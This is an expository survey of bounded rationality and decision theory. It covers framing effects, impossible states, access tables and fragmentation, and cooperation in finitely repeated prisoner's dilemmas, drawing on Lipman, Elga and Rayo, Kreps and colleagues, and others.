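Savage started with states and outcomes and derived probabilities and utilities. Here the theorem provides all four, but the agent's preferences only loosely constrain them. Suppose an agent ranks action a first, "if t then a, else b" second, "if t then b, else a" third, and action b last. Any probability for t above one half fits this ranking, so we can't tell whether the agent thinks t is barely more likely than not or almost certain. Allowing programs that randomise between actions narrows the possibilities but still doesn't determine the states.

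The freedom to construct outcomes also makes the theorem easier to satisfy. Its proof gives each action a value that may depend on the state, then relabels the outcomes so that this dependence disappears. For example, waiting in a dry week and waiting in a hailstorm can be different outcomes. Blume and colleagues accept that interpreting the resulting numbers as beliefs and desires makes sense only if the outcomes have some independent justification. Cancellation still excludes some patterns of choice, and an experimenter can test for them without guessing how the subject divides up the world.

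### Two wordings of the same facts

In a problem by Kahneman and Tversky, a disease threatens 600 patients and there are two plans for treating them. Under plan A, 200 patients will be saved. Under plan B, there is a one-third chance that all 600 will be saved and a two-thirds chance that none will. Most people choose A. But most people choose B when told instead that 400 patients will die under plan A, and that under plan B there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will.

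Researchers call this a framing effect, meaning that people choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. Barbara McNeil and colleagues found a similar effect in 1982 with real treatments for lung cancer. One group read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the operation, 68 are alive after one year and 34 are alive after five years. Of 100 people who have radiation, all survive the treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 are alive after five years. Only 18% of this group preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those who read the same figures as numbers of deaths.

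In constructive decision theory, the two wordings are two different tests, and nothing in the axioms forces an agent to treat them as equivalent. For example, a hospital director might divide the 600-patient problem into these states:

| State | Probability | Utility of plan A | Utility of plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the "saved" wording is true | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the "dead" wording is true | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
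| Both are true | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

When she reads the "saved" wording, she rules out the second state and prefers plan A. When she reads the "dead" wording, she rules out the first state. Plan A is then worth 0.2/0.6, or one third, and plan B is worth two thirds, so she prefers B. She maximises expected utility both times and satisfies cancellation. If her theory included the fact that 200 saved out of 600 means 400 dead, only the third state would remain, and she would choose A under both wordings.

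Blume and colleagues suggest measuring framing bias by the probability that the agent gives to states where only one of two equivalent descriptions holds. For the director this is 0.8. But the theorem does not determine the probabilities uniquely, so it does not determine the measure uniquely either. Probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 would rank all the programs that she can build from these two plans in exactly the same way, but would put the bias at 0.9.

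David Ahn and Haluk Ergin represent framing without giving up Savage's states. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) explains that they treat a description as a way of dividing the states into groups, so the same event can have several descriptions. Their approach needs a given set of states, whereas Blume and colleagues derive the states.

### Impossible states

Subtraction shows that two of the director's three states are impossible. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, shows that some such states are unavoidable if an agent doesn't know everything that follows from what it knows. He imagines offering someone either $100 or a box. The box is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1, and otherwise contains $200. Suppose the digit isn't 1. The box then contains $200 in every logically possible state, so it is equivalent to a sure $200 in Savage's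 theory. To represent the person's doubt, we have to include a state in which the digit is 1.

Lipman gives three reasons against adding every impossible state to Savage's framework. First, if the agent can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits, we would need at least 100,000 states, and the agent would have to rank a vastly larger set of acts, which is an odd requirement for a limited reasoner. Second, we would have no principle for deciding which impossibilities to include. Third, we would have to ask what the agent would prefer after learning something impossible, such as that envelope A contains $10 more than B, B contains $10 more than C, and C contains $10 more than A.

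Lipman instead starts with the possible states and with what the agent prefers after receiving each consistent set of information. If two sets are logically equivalent but lead to different preferences, the agent has missed the equivalence, and Lipman adds impossible states in which one set is true and the other isn't. These states are part of our description of the agent's preferences, like its utilities, and the agent never has to consider them as such.

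He needs two main axioms. Representability requires that a utility function fits the agent's preferences after each set of information. Consistency concerns when the agent treats some information as making other information redundant. Roughly, A is at least as informative as B for an agent if learning B after A would not change its preferences. The axiom requires this relation to be transitive, and it requires A to be at least as informative as a collection of facts exactly when A is at least as informative as each fact separately. With one further technical condition, these axioms guarantee that the agent maximises expected utility over the enlarged set of states.

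Lipman points out that consistency excludes some ordinary kinds of bounded reasoning. Suppose A implies B, B implies C, and someone has time for only one step. He can work out B if he is told A, and C if he is told B. But if he is told only A, he never reaches C, so the relation isn't transitive. The axioms therefore suit an agent that completely overlooks certain connections better than one that runs out of time, such as a chess player with three minutes for a move.

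Blume and colleagues can also represent failures of logic. They drop the requirement that the agent understands "and" and "not" correctly, and limit the tests it can use to a finite list. Their theorem still holds, even though the agent may then fail to notice that two complicated combinations of tests must always have the same answer.

### Lists, menus and trees

So far, the descriptions have differed in their words. Options also reach people in some arrangement, such as a search result with ten items per page or a wine list sorted by country. Oliva and Zahn (2020), in *On Rational Choice and the Representation of Decision Problems*, ask when a procedure for choosing from such an arrangement always picks the option that is highest in some fixed, strict ranking. They prove that this happens exactly when the procedure has two properties:

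- It is extensional: it makes the same choice from the same set of options, however someone arranges them.
- It is inductive: it chooses either an option that is immediately visible or the option it would choose from one of the smaller parts of the arrangement, such as the remaining pages.

Simon's homeowner sells to the first buyer who offers at least $15,000. Her procedure is inductive, because she either accepts the current offer or does whatever she would do with the rest. But it isn't extensional, because the order of the offers matters. If the offers are $15,000 and $18,000, she accepts whichever comes first. A diner who orders his usual dish from any menu with more than ten items, and the best dish from a shorter one, has a procedure that is extensional but not inductive. The order of the menu doesn't affect his choice, but he may pass over a dish on a long menu that he would have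 chosen from part of it.

Oliva and Zahn show that rational agents can use the arrangement of their options as a shortcut if the arrangement is reliable, although the theorem seems to require them to ignore it. If a list of mattresses always runs from hard to soft, a shopper who likes hard ones can take the first and get the hardest without looking at the others. Satisficing likewise always fits some strict ranking if every list follows the same fixed order.

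But that ranking may not be the agent's own. If buyers always approached the homeowner in order of their offers, lowest first, she would choose $15,000 over $18,000 every time, as if she preferred less money. Her choices would be consistent, but a different order would have served her better.

### Discovering new possibilities

An agent may also realise that its description of the problem is missing something. Blume and colleagues can use conditionalisation to model an agent that learns the answer to a test or fills a gap in its preferences. They leave agents that become aware of a new test for later work, since such an agent had assigned no probability to the test's answer.

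The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø propose a rule for this case called reverse Bayesianism. When an agent discovers a possibility outside its old list, it lowers the probabilities of the old possibilities to make room for the new one, but keeps their ratios to one another the same. Suppose the grower learns that beetles can destroy a crop overnight, and gives this a probability of 0.1. The probability of hail drops from 0.3 to 0.27 and that of a dry week without beetles becomes 0.63, so the ratio is still 3 to 7. If beetles would leave her nothing, waiting is worth 63 and she still waits. If she gave beetles a probability of 0.2, waiting would be worth 56 and she would pick early.

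The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a discovery can be evidence about the old possibilities. For example, the grower may have based her 0.3 for hail on old records of damaged fruit. If beetles leave the same marks as hail, beetles probably caused some of that damage. She should then move probability from hail to beetles without changing the probability of dry weeks, which changes the ratio of hail to dry weeks. The rule is a reasonable default when the discovery has no bearing on the old evidence, but it doesn't determine how much probability the agent should give the new possibility.

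An agent can also prepare for surprises that it can't name. The grower might want a contract that allows a later delivery date, even though she can't think of a reason to use it. Lipman cites David Kreps's result that we can represent this preference for keeping options open by adding states in which the later date is better. Hammond (2025), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, considers decision trees that grow over time in ways nobody can fully model. He draws on Joseph Schumpeter's account of entrepreneurs, whose inventions give other people options they hadn't imagined.

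### Whether every framing error is rational

Blume and colleagues claim only that framing effects are compatible with expected utility, once we allow for how the agent sees the problem. They take no position on whether agents like the hospital director, who can satisfy the axioms while choosing according to how the options are worded, are rational. They therefore avoid the conclusion, which the example may seem to support, that nobody ever makes a framing error.

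Some framing effects are still irrational under their theory. Cancellation requires an agent to be indifferent between two programs if the agent's own theory implies that they always lead to the same actions. Someone who agrees that 200 saved means 400 dead, but still prefers plan A under one wording and plan B under the other, violates cancellation. Lipman likewise sets aside people who recognise an equivalence but react to the wording anyway. We can check whether someone recognises the equivalence by asking her directly or by showing her both wordings together. Without such a check, we could use the theory to excuse almost any inconsistency by supposing that the agent missed something.

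A critic can still say that the director should have noticed, since subtracting 200 from 600 takes a second and hundreds of lives are at stake. Computing 10,000 digits of √2 by hand to win an extra $100, however, would be a waste of time. The axioms don't distinguish between these two failures, but a standard that accounts for the time and effort of thinking does. By that standard, the director made a serious mistake, while the person who took the $100 may have made none. So someone can be coherent relative to a description and still have chosen the description badly.

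### What makes a description better

One answer is that a description is good as long as it includes everything the agent cares about. This explains why neither administrator in Simon's Milwaukee study made an error, although each left out things that mattered to the other. Blume and colleagues imagine one investor who judges Google shares by their price relative to earnings and another who uses astrological tables. Each can be coherent in his own language, and they can trade even though neither understands the other's tests.

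But these investors presumably both want to make money, and we would expect one of them to do better. When people want the same results, we can compare descriptions by the results they lead to, as Russell and Subramanian compare programs. The grower could work out from her records how much she would have earned over many seasons by using each table. She would need only the results for this, not a complete list of states.

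By this test, a finer description isn't always better. If the table that includes prices is accurate, waiting is worth 62 and picking early is worth 60. The crude table with two states leads her to wait, while the table with three states leads her to pick early, so thinking about wind would have made her worse off. She could learn this from records only after many similar weeks, and records don't help with a possibility that has never occurred.

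### Exploitation through wording

Lipman suggests studying advertising and other kinds of persuasion as attempts to manipulate framing effects. Someone might also be able to use wording to build a money pump. Suppose the director has plan A in place, and a consultant charges a small fee for changing plans. He describes the plans in terms of deaths, and she pays to switch to B. He then describes them in terms of lives saved, and she pays to switch back.

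If she remembers both descriptions, the pump stops after she has paid two fees. She now knows that both descriptions are true, so only the third state in her table remains, and in that state she prefers A. She learns nothing new from hearing either description again. If she forgets each description when she hears the next, she will keep paying. The consultant could also invent further descriptions, and each might earn him more fees until she learned how it related to the others.

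Some framing effects let a bookmaker profit without any sequence of trades. In a 1993 experiment by Eric Johnson and colleagues, people offered more for insurance that covered hospitalisation for any disease or accident than for insurance that covered it for any reason. Suppose someone values a ticket that pays out in the narrower case at $45, and one that pays the same amount in the broader case at $40. A bookmaker can sell her the first, buy the second from her and keep the $5 difference, because whenever he owes her a payout, she owes him the same amount.

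A defender of these agents can reply that they lose because they don't know something, as the grower lost to the bookmaker who had computed a digit of π, and that incomplete knowledge isn't incoherence. The critic answers that the director and the insurance buyer, unlike the grower, already had everything they needed. The critic seems right about these two cases, because a moment's thought would have prevented the loss. The defence is stronger when it takes a lot of work to find that two descriptions are equivalent.

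Sellers can also profit from the order in which they list their products. A shopper who satisfices will buy the first acceptable item, so a shop can put the acceptable item with the highest profit margin at the top. The order doesn't affect what an extensional shopper buys, but if the shop lists 1,000 items, ten to a page, she may have to look through 100 pages to find the one she likes best.

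## Rational choice relative to the information an agent can access

The hospital director knew how to subtract 200 from 600, but this knowledge didn't come to mind when she had to choose. An agent with a good description of its problem can fail in the same way. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) therefore develop a decision theory for judging a choice by the information the agent can use when making it.

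They begin with a story about John Watson, Sherlock Holmes's companion. Professor Moriarty has given Watson a hard logic problem and will set off a bomb unless Watson answers correctly by noon. It is seconds before noon, Watson has never thought about the problem, and experienced logicians need hours to solve it. He then learns that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within reach. Reading the note takes slightly more effort than guessing. They ask whether he may rationally look at it.

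Obviously he may read the note, but standard theory implies that he shouldn't. Suppose the problem has two possible answers, the correct one is worth 100 and the wrong one 0, and reading the note first reduces the value by 0.1. The correct answer is a logical truth, so a coherent agent gives it probability 1. Answering at once is then worth 100, and reading first is worth 99.9. For someone who thinks the two answers equally likely, guessing is worth 50 and reading first is worth 99.9, but standard theory rules out such uncertainty about a logical truth.

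### Obvious steps and unobvious conclusions

The simplest fix is to let Watson's degrees of belief break the rules of probability, so that he can give the correct answer, 0.5. But without any rules, he could also think "it is sunny and windy" more likely than "it is sunny", which would be irrational for anyone who understands the word "and". We would like a rule that makes him respect the obvious entailments but lets him miss the others. Elga and Rayo prove that no such rule exists for an agent with a single set of degrees of belief.

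Write q(A) for the agent's degree of belief in sentence A. The agent respects the entailment from A to B if q(A) ≤ q(B). Now imagine a hidden two-digit number with digits a and b, and consider four claims:

1. a + b is a multiple of 3.
2. 9a + (a + b) is a multiple of 3.
3. 10a + b is a multiple of 3.
4. The hidden number is a multiple of 3.

Each claim follows easily from the one before. If the agent respects all three steps, then q(1) ≤ q(2) ≤ q(3) ≤ q(4), so q(1) ≤ q(4). Someone who is 90% sure of claim 1 must be at least 90% sure of claim 4. But many people who would accept every step have never noticed that claim 1 implies claim 4, and would give claim 4 a probability of one third. For their probabilities to fall from 0.9 to one third in three steps, at least one of the obvious steps must involve a drop of about 0.19 or more. The same argument works for chains of any length, so an agent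 that respects every step of a long proof must also respect the entailment from its first line to its last.

In *Logical omniscience* (2026), Schwarz describes using this chain to teach his ten-year-old daughter the rule about digits. He observes that she already knew everything he told her, and that his explanation only helped her put it together.

Incoherent degrees of belief also make it harder to say what an agent should do. Elga and Rayo imagine someone who has to press a piano key with her left hand. "Use the second finger from the left" and "use the fourth finger from the right" describe the same action, but an incoherent agent may assign them different expected utilities. We would then need a reason to evaluate the action under one description rather than the other.

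### Access tables

Elga and Rayo's solution is to give the agent several probability functions, each coherent, because information can be available for one purpose but not for another. A phone book sorted by name has the same entries as one sorted by number, but it is nearly useless for finding out who has a given number. Human memory works similarly. In an example from Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, Jack can immediately say which apartment Beatrice Ogden lives in, but he can't come up with her name when asked who lives in apartment 23-H.

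Or take two people who are trying to complete a six-letter English word that ends in MT. Both know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it. One of them writes DREA in the blanks, while the other can't think of the word and writes nothing. If we asked her whether "dreamt" ends in MT, she would say yes at once.

An access table represents an agent's state of mind by pairing each choice condition with its own probability function. A choice condition is a kind of situation in which she might have to choose. Suppose she gains 10 for completing a word correctly, loses 1 for writing wrong letters, and gets 0 for leaving the blanks empty.

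| Choice condition | Probability that "dreamt" is a word spelled D-R-E-A-M-T | Expected utility of writing DREA |
|---|---|---|
| Working on the puzzle, with "dreamt" in mind | 0.99 | 9.89 |
| Working on the puzzle, without "dreamt" in mind | 0.01 | −0.89 |

Elga and Rayo's rule is that an agent should maximise expected utility relative to the probability function for its present condition. The woman doesn't have "dreamt" in mind, so she is right to write nothing. For an agent whose table has only one row, this is the ordinary rule of expected utility.

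Elga and Rayo attribute beliefs to her based on everything the table predicts she would do, including what she would say if we asked her about "dreamt". The figure of 0.01 therefore doesn't mean that she believes "dreamt" is not a word.

A coherent probability function can leave Watson unsure of a logical truth because it assigns probabilities to possible worlds, and in some possible worlds people use words differently. For example, in a world where people use "and" as we use "or", "it is sunny and windy" is true on a windy day without sun. A function that gives such worlds some probability is coherent, but it doesn't respect the entailment from "it is sunny and windy" to "it is sunny".

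A logically competent agent must rule out these odd worlds when the relevant sentences are salient, meaning at the front of its mind. In Elga and Rayo's simple version, if A and B are salient, the agent must be certain that "not A", "A or B" and "A and B" are true exactly when the usual rules make them true. It needn't be certain of this for every sentence at once.

Elga and Rayo use the table to avoid the conclusion of their own proof. A row in which claims 1 and 2 are salient respects the step between them, and other rows respect the other steps, but no row has to respect the inference directly from claim 1 to claim 4. Competence is thus a property of the whole table. Their example is the logician Gottlob Frege, who understood the system he had invented but didn't see that it implied a contradiction until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902. Each obvious step was available to Frege in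 some condition, but no single row contained them all before the letter arrived.

Even this modest standard is demanding. The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci gave Elga and Rayo the example of a poker player who has "the card is an ace" and "the card is a heart" in mind and correctly gives them probabilities of 4/52 and 13/52. If she also gives the ace of hearts 1/52, the standard requires her to give "an ace or a heart" exactly 16/52. We wouldn't usually call her irrational for being slightly off. Elga and Rayo agree, and expect that an accurate account of what is obvious to people would be too messy to fit a neat formula.

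### What to think about next

In another story, an associate of Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if this sentence is true:

((S & ¬W) ∨ S) & (¬(W & S) & ((S & W) ∨ W)).

S means that it is sunny, and W means that it is windy. &, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". The part before the second & is true exactly when it is sunny, and the last part is true exactly when it is windy. The part between them is true exactly when it is not both sunny and windy, so the whole sentence is a contradiction and the bet is worthless.

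Watson doesn't see this immediately. Suppose the probability function for his present condition assigns the sentence a probability of 0.25. Buying the bet then has an expected value of 0.25 × £100 − £5 = £20 for him, so if he had to decide at once, he should buy it.

But Watson can also stop to think, and Elga and Rayo treat attending to part of the sentence as one more option. He first considers "S" and "¬W", and becomes certain that "S & ¬W" is true exactly when both of them are. Every row of his table is then conditionalised on this information. Next he considers "S & ¬W" together with "S", and every row is conditionalised on the fact that "(S & ¬W) ∨ S" is true exactly when "S" is. After several more steps, the whole sentence has probability 0 in every row, and he declines the bet.

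We can also use his present probabilities to work out whether he should start. By his own estimate, a full analysis has a 0.25 chance of showing that the sentence is true, in which case he will buy the bet and gain £95. Otherwise he will decline and lose nothing. The analysis is therefore worth £23.75 before we subtract the effort, and he should do it if the effort costs him less than £3.75. Going back over a part he has already analysed would gain him nothing, and dwelling on a sweet childhood memory would gain him only pleasure. A single step won't change his decision, so he has to value it as the start of a series, as the fruit grower did with her two notebooks.

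Elga and Rayo intend their rule as a standard an observer can use to assess Watson, who doesn't do any of these calculations himself. They acknowledge that requiring him to deliberate about whether to deliberate would lead to a regress, and they leave that problem for further work.

### Too much logic in each part

Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, object that each fragment of a fragmented mind still contains too much logical knowledge. If some premises and the rules of inference are true in a possible world, so is everything that follows from them. A fragment that contains a few premises and the rules therefore also contains all their consequences, however remote.

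Suppose Watson has taken a course in logic and knows how "and", "or" and "not" work for all sentences. Any row that contains this general knowledge gives Moriarty's sentence a probability of 0 before Watson has analysed any of it. First-year students know the same rules, but they can't assign that probability without analysing the sentence.

One possible answer is that the mind has so many parts that none contains both premises and rules. Bjerring and Tang reply that nothing would then ensure that people draw even the simplest conclusions. Another possible answer is that someone can know a rule in general but fail to recognise an instance of it. This happens when people misread the structure of a formula, but here the agent understands every sentence involved.

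Elga and Rayo's model avoids the problem formally, because a row needs to contain only what the rules imply for salient sentences. Bjerring and Tang find it arbitrary to deny that a row could contain the general rule, and they question how the model limits what is salient. They ask why someone who has "S₁", "S₂" and "S₁ & S₂" in mind couldn't also consider "S₂ & (S₁ & S₂)". Elga and Rayo's rule does cover that sentence, since it joins two salient ones. But the rule doesn't cover a sentence that adds another "and" to that one, unless that one becomes salient too, so the same question arises again. Answering it requires a theory of attention, which Elga and Rayo don't offer.

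A referee suggested to Bjerring and Tang that knowing a rule might consist in generally following it across different parts of the mind. This fits Elga and Rayo's view that beliefs belong to the whole table. Bjerring and Tang respond that the suggestion requires an account of how the parts combine, and that it doesn't rule out people also knowing the rule as a single general fact.

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* extends the objection to ordinary beliefs. The philosopher David Lewis once thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explained the inconsistency by assigning his beliefs about the two directions to different fragments. But the fragment in which the street ran east–west and was parallel to the railway implies that the railway didn't run north–south. If Lewis's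 explanation were right, there should have been situations in which he would have denied that the railway ran north–south, but there may well have been none.

The article proposes to explain such failures by how a mind processes its information, without dividing its beliefs. It describes a machine that is given two formulas and a fixed time to transform one into the other by a rule of inference. The machine can confirm that s₁ entails s₂, and that s₂ entails s₃, but run out of time before it gets from s₁ to s₃. This explains more naturally why people fail at long chains of inference. But unlike the mechanism alone, an access table shows which option Watson should choose at noon.

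### Three facts but not eight

Schwarz also thinks that fragmentation is too crude. People can usually combine two or three relevant facts and act on the result, but they fail with seven or eight, and he knows of no fragmentation model that accounts for this. In his example, a weak chess player makes a move that allows checkmate in two. The player knows that the opponent can move the bishop, what the only two replies would be, and how each leads to mate, but doesn't put these facts together.

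Elga and Rayo's account of thinking makes the difficulty worse because it assumes perfect memory. Whatever Watson learns at one step stays available in every row, so once he has attended to eight facts one at a time, he has combined them all as easily as he would have combined two. Elga and Rayo say they could relax the assumption of perfect memory. One could also draw up a table in which no condition has more than three salient facts, but this would record the limit without explaining it.

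Schwarz nevertheless prefers fragmentation to adding impossible states, which is Lipman's approach. If the chess player believed in an impossible situation where the move was safe, it is hard to say what that situation was like, because the bishop could still move in it and the player had no further reply. The player already had all the information but couldn't use it.

### Whether behaviour reveals the parts

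We can't see the rows of an access table, so we have to infer them from what someone does. Aronowitz argues in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent* that the same behaviour often fits several ways of dividing an agent into parts, and that whether the agent counts as rational depends on which division we use.

Her main example is a diner who slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles, but orders the Xi'an noodles after noticing that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which she likes less than Xi'an noodles. Psychologists have observed many reversals of this kind. We can model the diner as drawing noisy samples from an underlying ranking of the dishes. On one interpretation, that ranking is her real preference, and seeing a worse noodle dish gives her a hint about how much she likes the better one. Her preferences are then consistent, but her choices don't always reflect them. On the other interpretation,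 her preferences are her tendencies to draw certain samples, so her choices always reflect her preferences, but those preferences have no fixed order.

Both interpretations use the same mathematics and predict the same orders. Aronowitz argues that we can't use ideal decision theory to choose between them, because it concerns only which choices an agent makes in which circumstances. Brain scans can't help either until we have a criterion for what counts as a preference in the brain. Simplicity helps only if someone's behaviour is almost perfectly consistent or extremely erratic.

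Aronowitz discusses agents that sample, but access tables raise a similar question. We could describe the woman with the crossword as having two probability functions, or as having one well-informed function from which she retrieves information poorly. Elga and Rayo say their tables are neutral about the mechanism, and allow that a table may be merely a useful model. This protects their account from objections based on psychology, but leaves open whether the woman is an incoherent agent acting sensibly on part of what she believes or a coherent agent with a bad memory.

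### Coherence within one decision

An agent's values can also differ between occasions. Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, cites an experiment in which college students compared two jobs. Job A paid $31,500 with 15 days of holiday, and job B paid $36,500 with 5 days. When asked to choose, most students took B. But when asked what salary would make a job with 5 days of holiday exactly as good as A, most named more than $36,500, which implies that they preferred A to B.

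Kim takes such results to show that people often construct their preferences for the decision at hand. He argues that rationality can't require what nobody can do, so it can't require all of someone's preferences to fit together across every possible decision. To meet that requirement, she would have to consider every possible consequence, including owning a donkey in a blue hat, and nobody can do this.

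He therefore requires coherence only within a single decision and relative to a goal. The goal selects which values matter and how to trade them off. For example, a runner who wants to finish a marathon without lasting damage should prefer finishing in pain to dropping out in good health, but should drop out to avoid permanent injury. If her goal were to finish no matter what, she should keep running even then.

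This standard seems far too easy to meet. Suppose Steve can choose between two bets with the same expected winnings, one of which comes with a guaranteed flogging. If his only goal is money, he can coherently be indifferent between them. Kim replies that Steve has chosen his goal badly, and that we can assess this choice as a separate decision. We can also assess how someone chooses goals across several decisions. The students may have had a sensible goal each time, such as saving money when they chose between jobs and having time to travel when they named a salary, but they had no consistent strategy for comparing jobs.

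Kim, like Elga and Rayo, judges a choice relative to the agent's condition at the time. Kim lets the agent's goals vary, while Elga and Rayo vary the information the agent can access. Steve could easily have adopted a better goal, but the woman with the crossword can't decide to remember "dreamt". Elga and Rayo note that one could combine the two ideas by giving each row of an access table its own values as well as its own probabilities.

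### Coherent parts and an incoherent whole

A bookmaker who knows the answer can exploit the woman with the crossword. While she looks at the blanks, she thinks it very unlikely that any English word ends in MT, so for €0.05 she sells him a ticket that pays €1 if one does. He then says "dreamt" and sells the ticket back to her for €0.99. Each trade was acceptable by her probabilities at the time, yet he has made €0.94 whether or not such a word exists. She is open to a Dutch book because her probabilities change between the trades, even though no single row of her table is open to one.

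For such an agent, "coherent" describes the choices it makes in one condition. Each row has probabilities that satisfy the axioms, but no single probability function fits all the agent's choices, so we can't predict what it will do without knowing what it has in mind. Elga and Rayo don't count this disunity as irrational in itself, but they require an agent to think further when that is worth the effort, which tends to make its probabilities agree across rows. By this standard, the director should have combined the two wordings, but Watson wasn't at fault for not knowing the answer, because he had no time to solve the problem before noon.

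The claim that the parts are coherent also needs a limit on the number of parts. If we gave every choice its own row, we could make any agent's parts coherent, just as Shah could find a utility function for a twitching robot. Elga and Rayo therefore want a table to have enough rows to capture the agent's rational behaviour, but few enough to describe it systematically, and they leave the balance to judgement. We learn something about an agent from an access table only if the same row correctly predicts many different choices.

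## Games in which another player may be irrational

When the fruit grower's best choice depends on what her neighbour will do, game theorists usually assume common knowledge of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes common knowledge from mutual knowledge, which requires only that everyone knows something. If every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, they have mutual knowledge of it, even if each thinks nobody else knows. If one of them says so aloud, it becomes common knowledge, because everyone then also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

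### Reasoning back from the last week

The philosopher David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens at different times. Each will lose much of the crop without the other's help. The farmer whose corn ripens later would have to help first, and she reasons that once the other farmer's corn is harvested, he will have nothing to gain by helping her. So she doesn't help him, he doesn't help her, and both lose corn they could have saved.

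Now suppose that the grower and her neighbour can lend each other pickers every week for N weeks, and that both know N. Lending is cooperating and refusing is defecting. The table gives the grower's payoff for the week, then the neighbour's.

| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grower cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 1.5 |
| Grower defects | 1.5, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so each player does better in any given week by defecting. Each wants the highest total over the N weeks. In the last week there are no later weeks to affect, so both defect. In the week before, both know that they will defect in the last week whatever happens now, so they have no reason to cooperate then either. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to every earlier week. Players who follow it each end with a total of 0, when both could have had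 N.

Each additional week requires another layer of knowledge. In the last week, the grower only has to be rational herself. In the week before, she also has to know that her neighbour is rational, since otherwise she might hope to earn his cooperation in the last week. One week earlier, she has to know that he knows that she is rational. A ten-week game requires nine layers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether we should expect players to lack this knowledge as games get longer. The players must also work out what would happen after moves that, according to the argument, nobody will make. If the neighbour cooperated in the first week, the grower would have to keep believing that he is rational. The same kind of trust undermined the early money pumps against far-sighted agents.

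In experiments, people usually cooperate for at least part of the game and earn more than backward induction would give them.

### A small chance of tit-for-tat

One explanation for cooperation in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma is that neither player is quite sure the other is rational. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) let one player assign a small probability δ to the other being an irrational type, which follows a fixed rule and doesn't maximise the payoffs written in the game. Their irrational type plays tit-for-tat, which means it cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move.

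Suppose the grower thinks there is a 10% chance that her neighbour is like this, so δ is 0.1. Kreps and colleagues look at sequential equilibria. In a sequential equilibrium, each player's strategy is best from every point onwards, given the other's strategy and the player's own beliefs, and players update those beliefs by conditionalisation wherever they can. With the payoffs in the table, the argument runs as follows.

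1. If the neighbour ever departs from tit-for-tat, he reveals that he is rational. Backward induction then applies to the remaining weeks, and both get 0 from then on.
2. If the grower defects, the neighbour defects the following week, whether he is rational or not. The tit-for-tat type does so automatically. A rational neighbour who cooperated would give himself away and gain nothing by it.
3. The grower can cooperate until her neighbour defects, and then defect for the rest of the game. Let n be the number of weeks left and q her present probability that he is the tit-for-tat type. This plan gets her n if he is, and −1 at worst if he isn't, so she can expect at least qn − 1. If she defected last week, she must first sit through a week of retaliation, and can expect at least q(n − 1) − 2.
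4. A rational neighbour can imitate tit-for-tat. His total will then be within 2.5 of hers, because the weeks in which he defects alone alternate with the weeks in which she does. He can therefore expect at least q(n − 1) − 4.5.
5. If he defects when tit-for-tat would cooperate, he gets at most 1.5 that week and 0 afterwards. If he keeps up the imitation, he gets at least −1 that week and at least q(n − 2) − 4.5 from the rest. Imitation is better whenever q(n − 2) − 5.5 > 1.5, which means n > 7/q + 2.

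When q is 0.1, a rational neighbour imitates tit-for-tat as long as more than 72 weeks remain. During that time, both types act alike, so the grower learns nothing from the neighbour's behaviour and q stays at 0.1.

She is therefore playing against tit-for-tat for most of the game, whoever her neighbour is. If she defects for a week and then goes back to cooperating, she gets 1.5 and −1 instead of 1 and 1. A longer run of defection costs her more than 1 for each week of it. Since she could secure almost the full reward by cooperating, she can't afford to defect often. Kreps and colleagues show that she defects at most 8/δ + 2 times before the final stretch of 7/δ + 2 weeks, and that each of these defections provokes one in return. The number of weeks in which anybody defects is therefore at most

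(7/δ + 2) + 2(8/δ + 2) = 23/δ + 6.

This bound is 236 weeks when δ is 0.1, and it doesn't depend on N. The two therefore cooperate in at least 764 weeks of a 1,000-week game, and in more than 99.7% of a 100,000-week game. If we consider only equilibria where neither player could do better in another equilibrium without the other doing worse, nobody defects until 73 weeks remain.

The bound is loose. If the grower were certain that she faced tit-for-tat, the bound would fall only from 73 weeks to ten, although she would defect only in the last week. It is also uninformative about short games. With δ at 0.001 it exceeds 23,000 weeks, so when the doubt is this small, the theorem is informative only about very long games.

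### Doubts about doubts

The grower need not doubt that her neighbour is rational. Suppose she has found out that he is, but he isn't sure that she has. He still imitates tit-for-tat, hoping she will take him for the irrational type, and she plays along because she also does better if they cooperate. Kreps and colleagues also consider a case in which he knows that she has found out, but she isn't sure that he knows. He keeps imitating tit-for-tat although he knows she isn't fooled, and she acts as if she were, in case he doesn't know that she has found out. They say that their result holds in both cases and in longer chains of uncertainty about what the other knows. Cooperation until near the end is rational as long as it isn't common knowledge that he is not the tit-for-tat type.

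They also consider a milder doubt, that the neighbour may be rational but enjoy cooperating, so he would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit her. If each player thinks the other may be like this, there is an equilibrium in which both cooperate until the last few weeks, but there are also equilibria without lasting cooperation. If only one player has the doubt, the only equilibrium is for both to defect throughout. So the result is weaker when the suspected type differs from an ordinary player only in its weekly payoffs.

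### Opponents with short memories

Aumann and Sorin point out in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall* (1989) that tit-for-tat is both an assumption and a conclusion of the 1982 theorem. A more convincing result would start with many irrational types and still show that the players end up cooperating. They prove such a result for games of common interest, in which one outcome is better for both players than every other.

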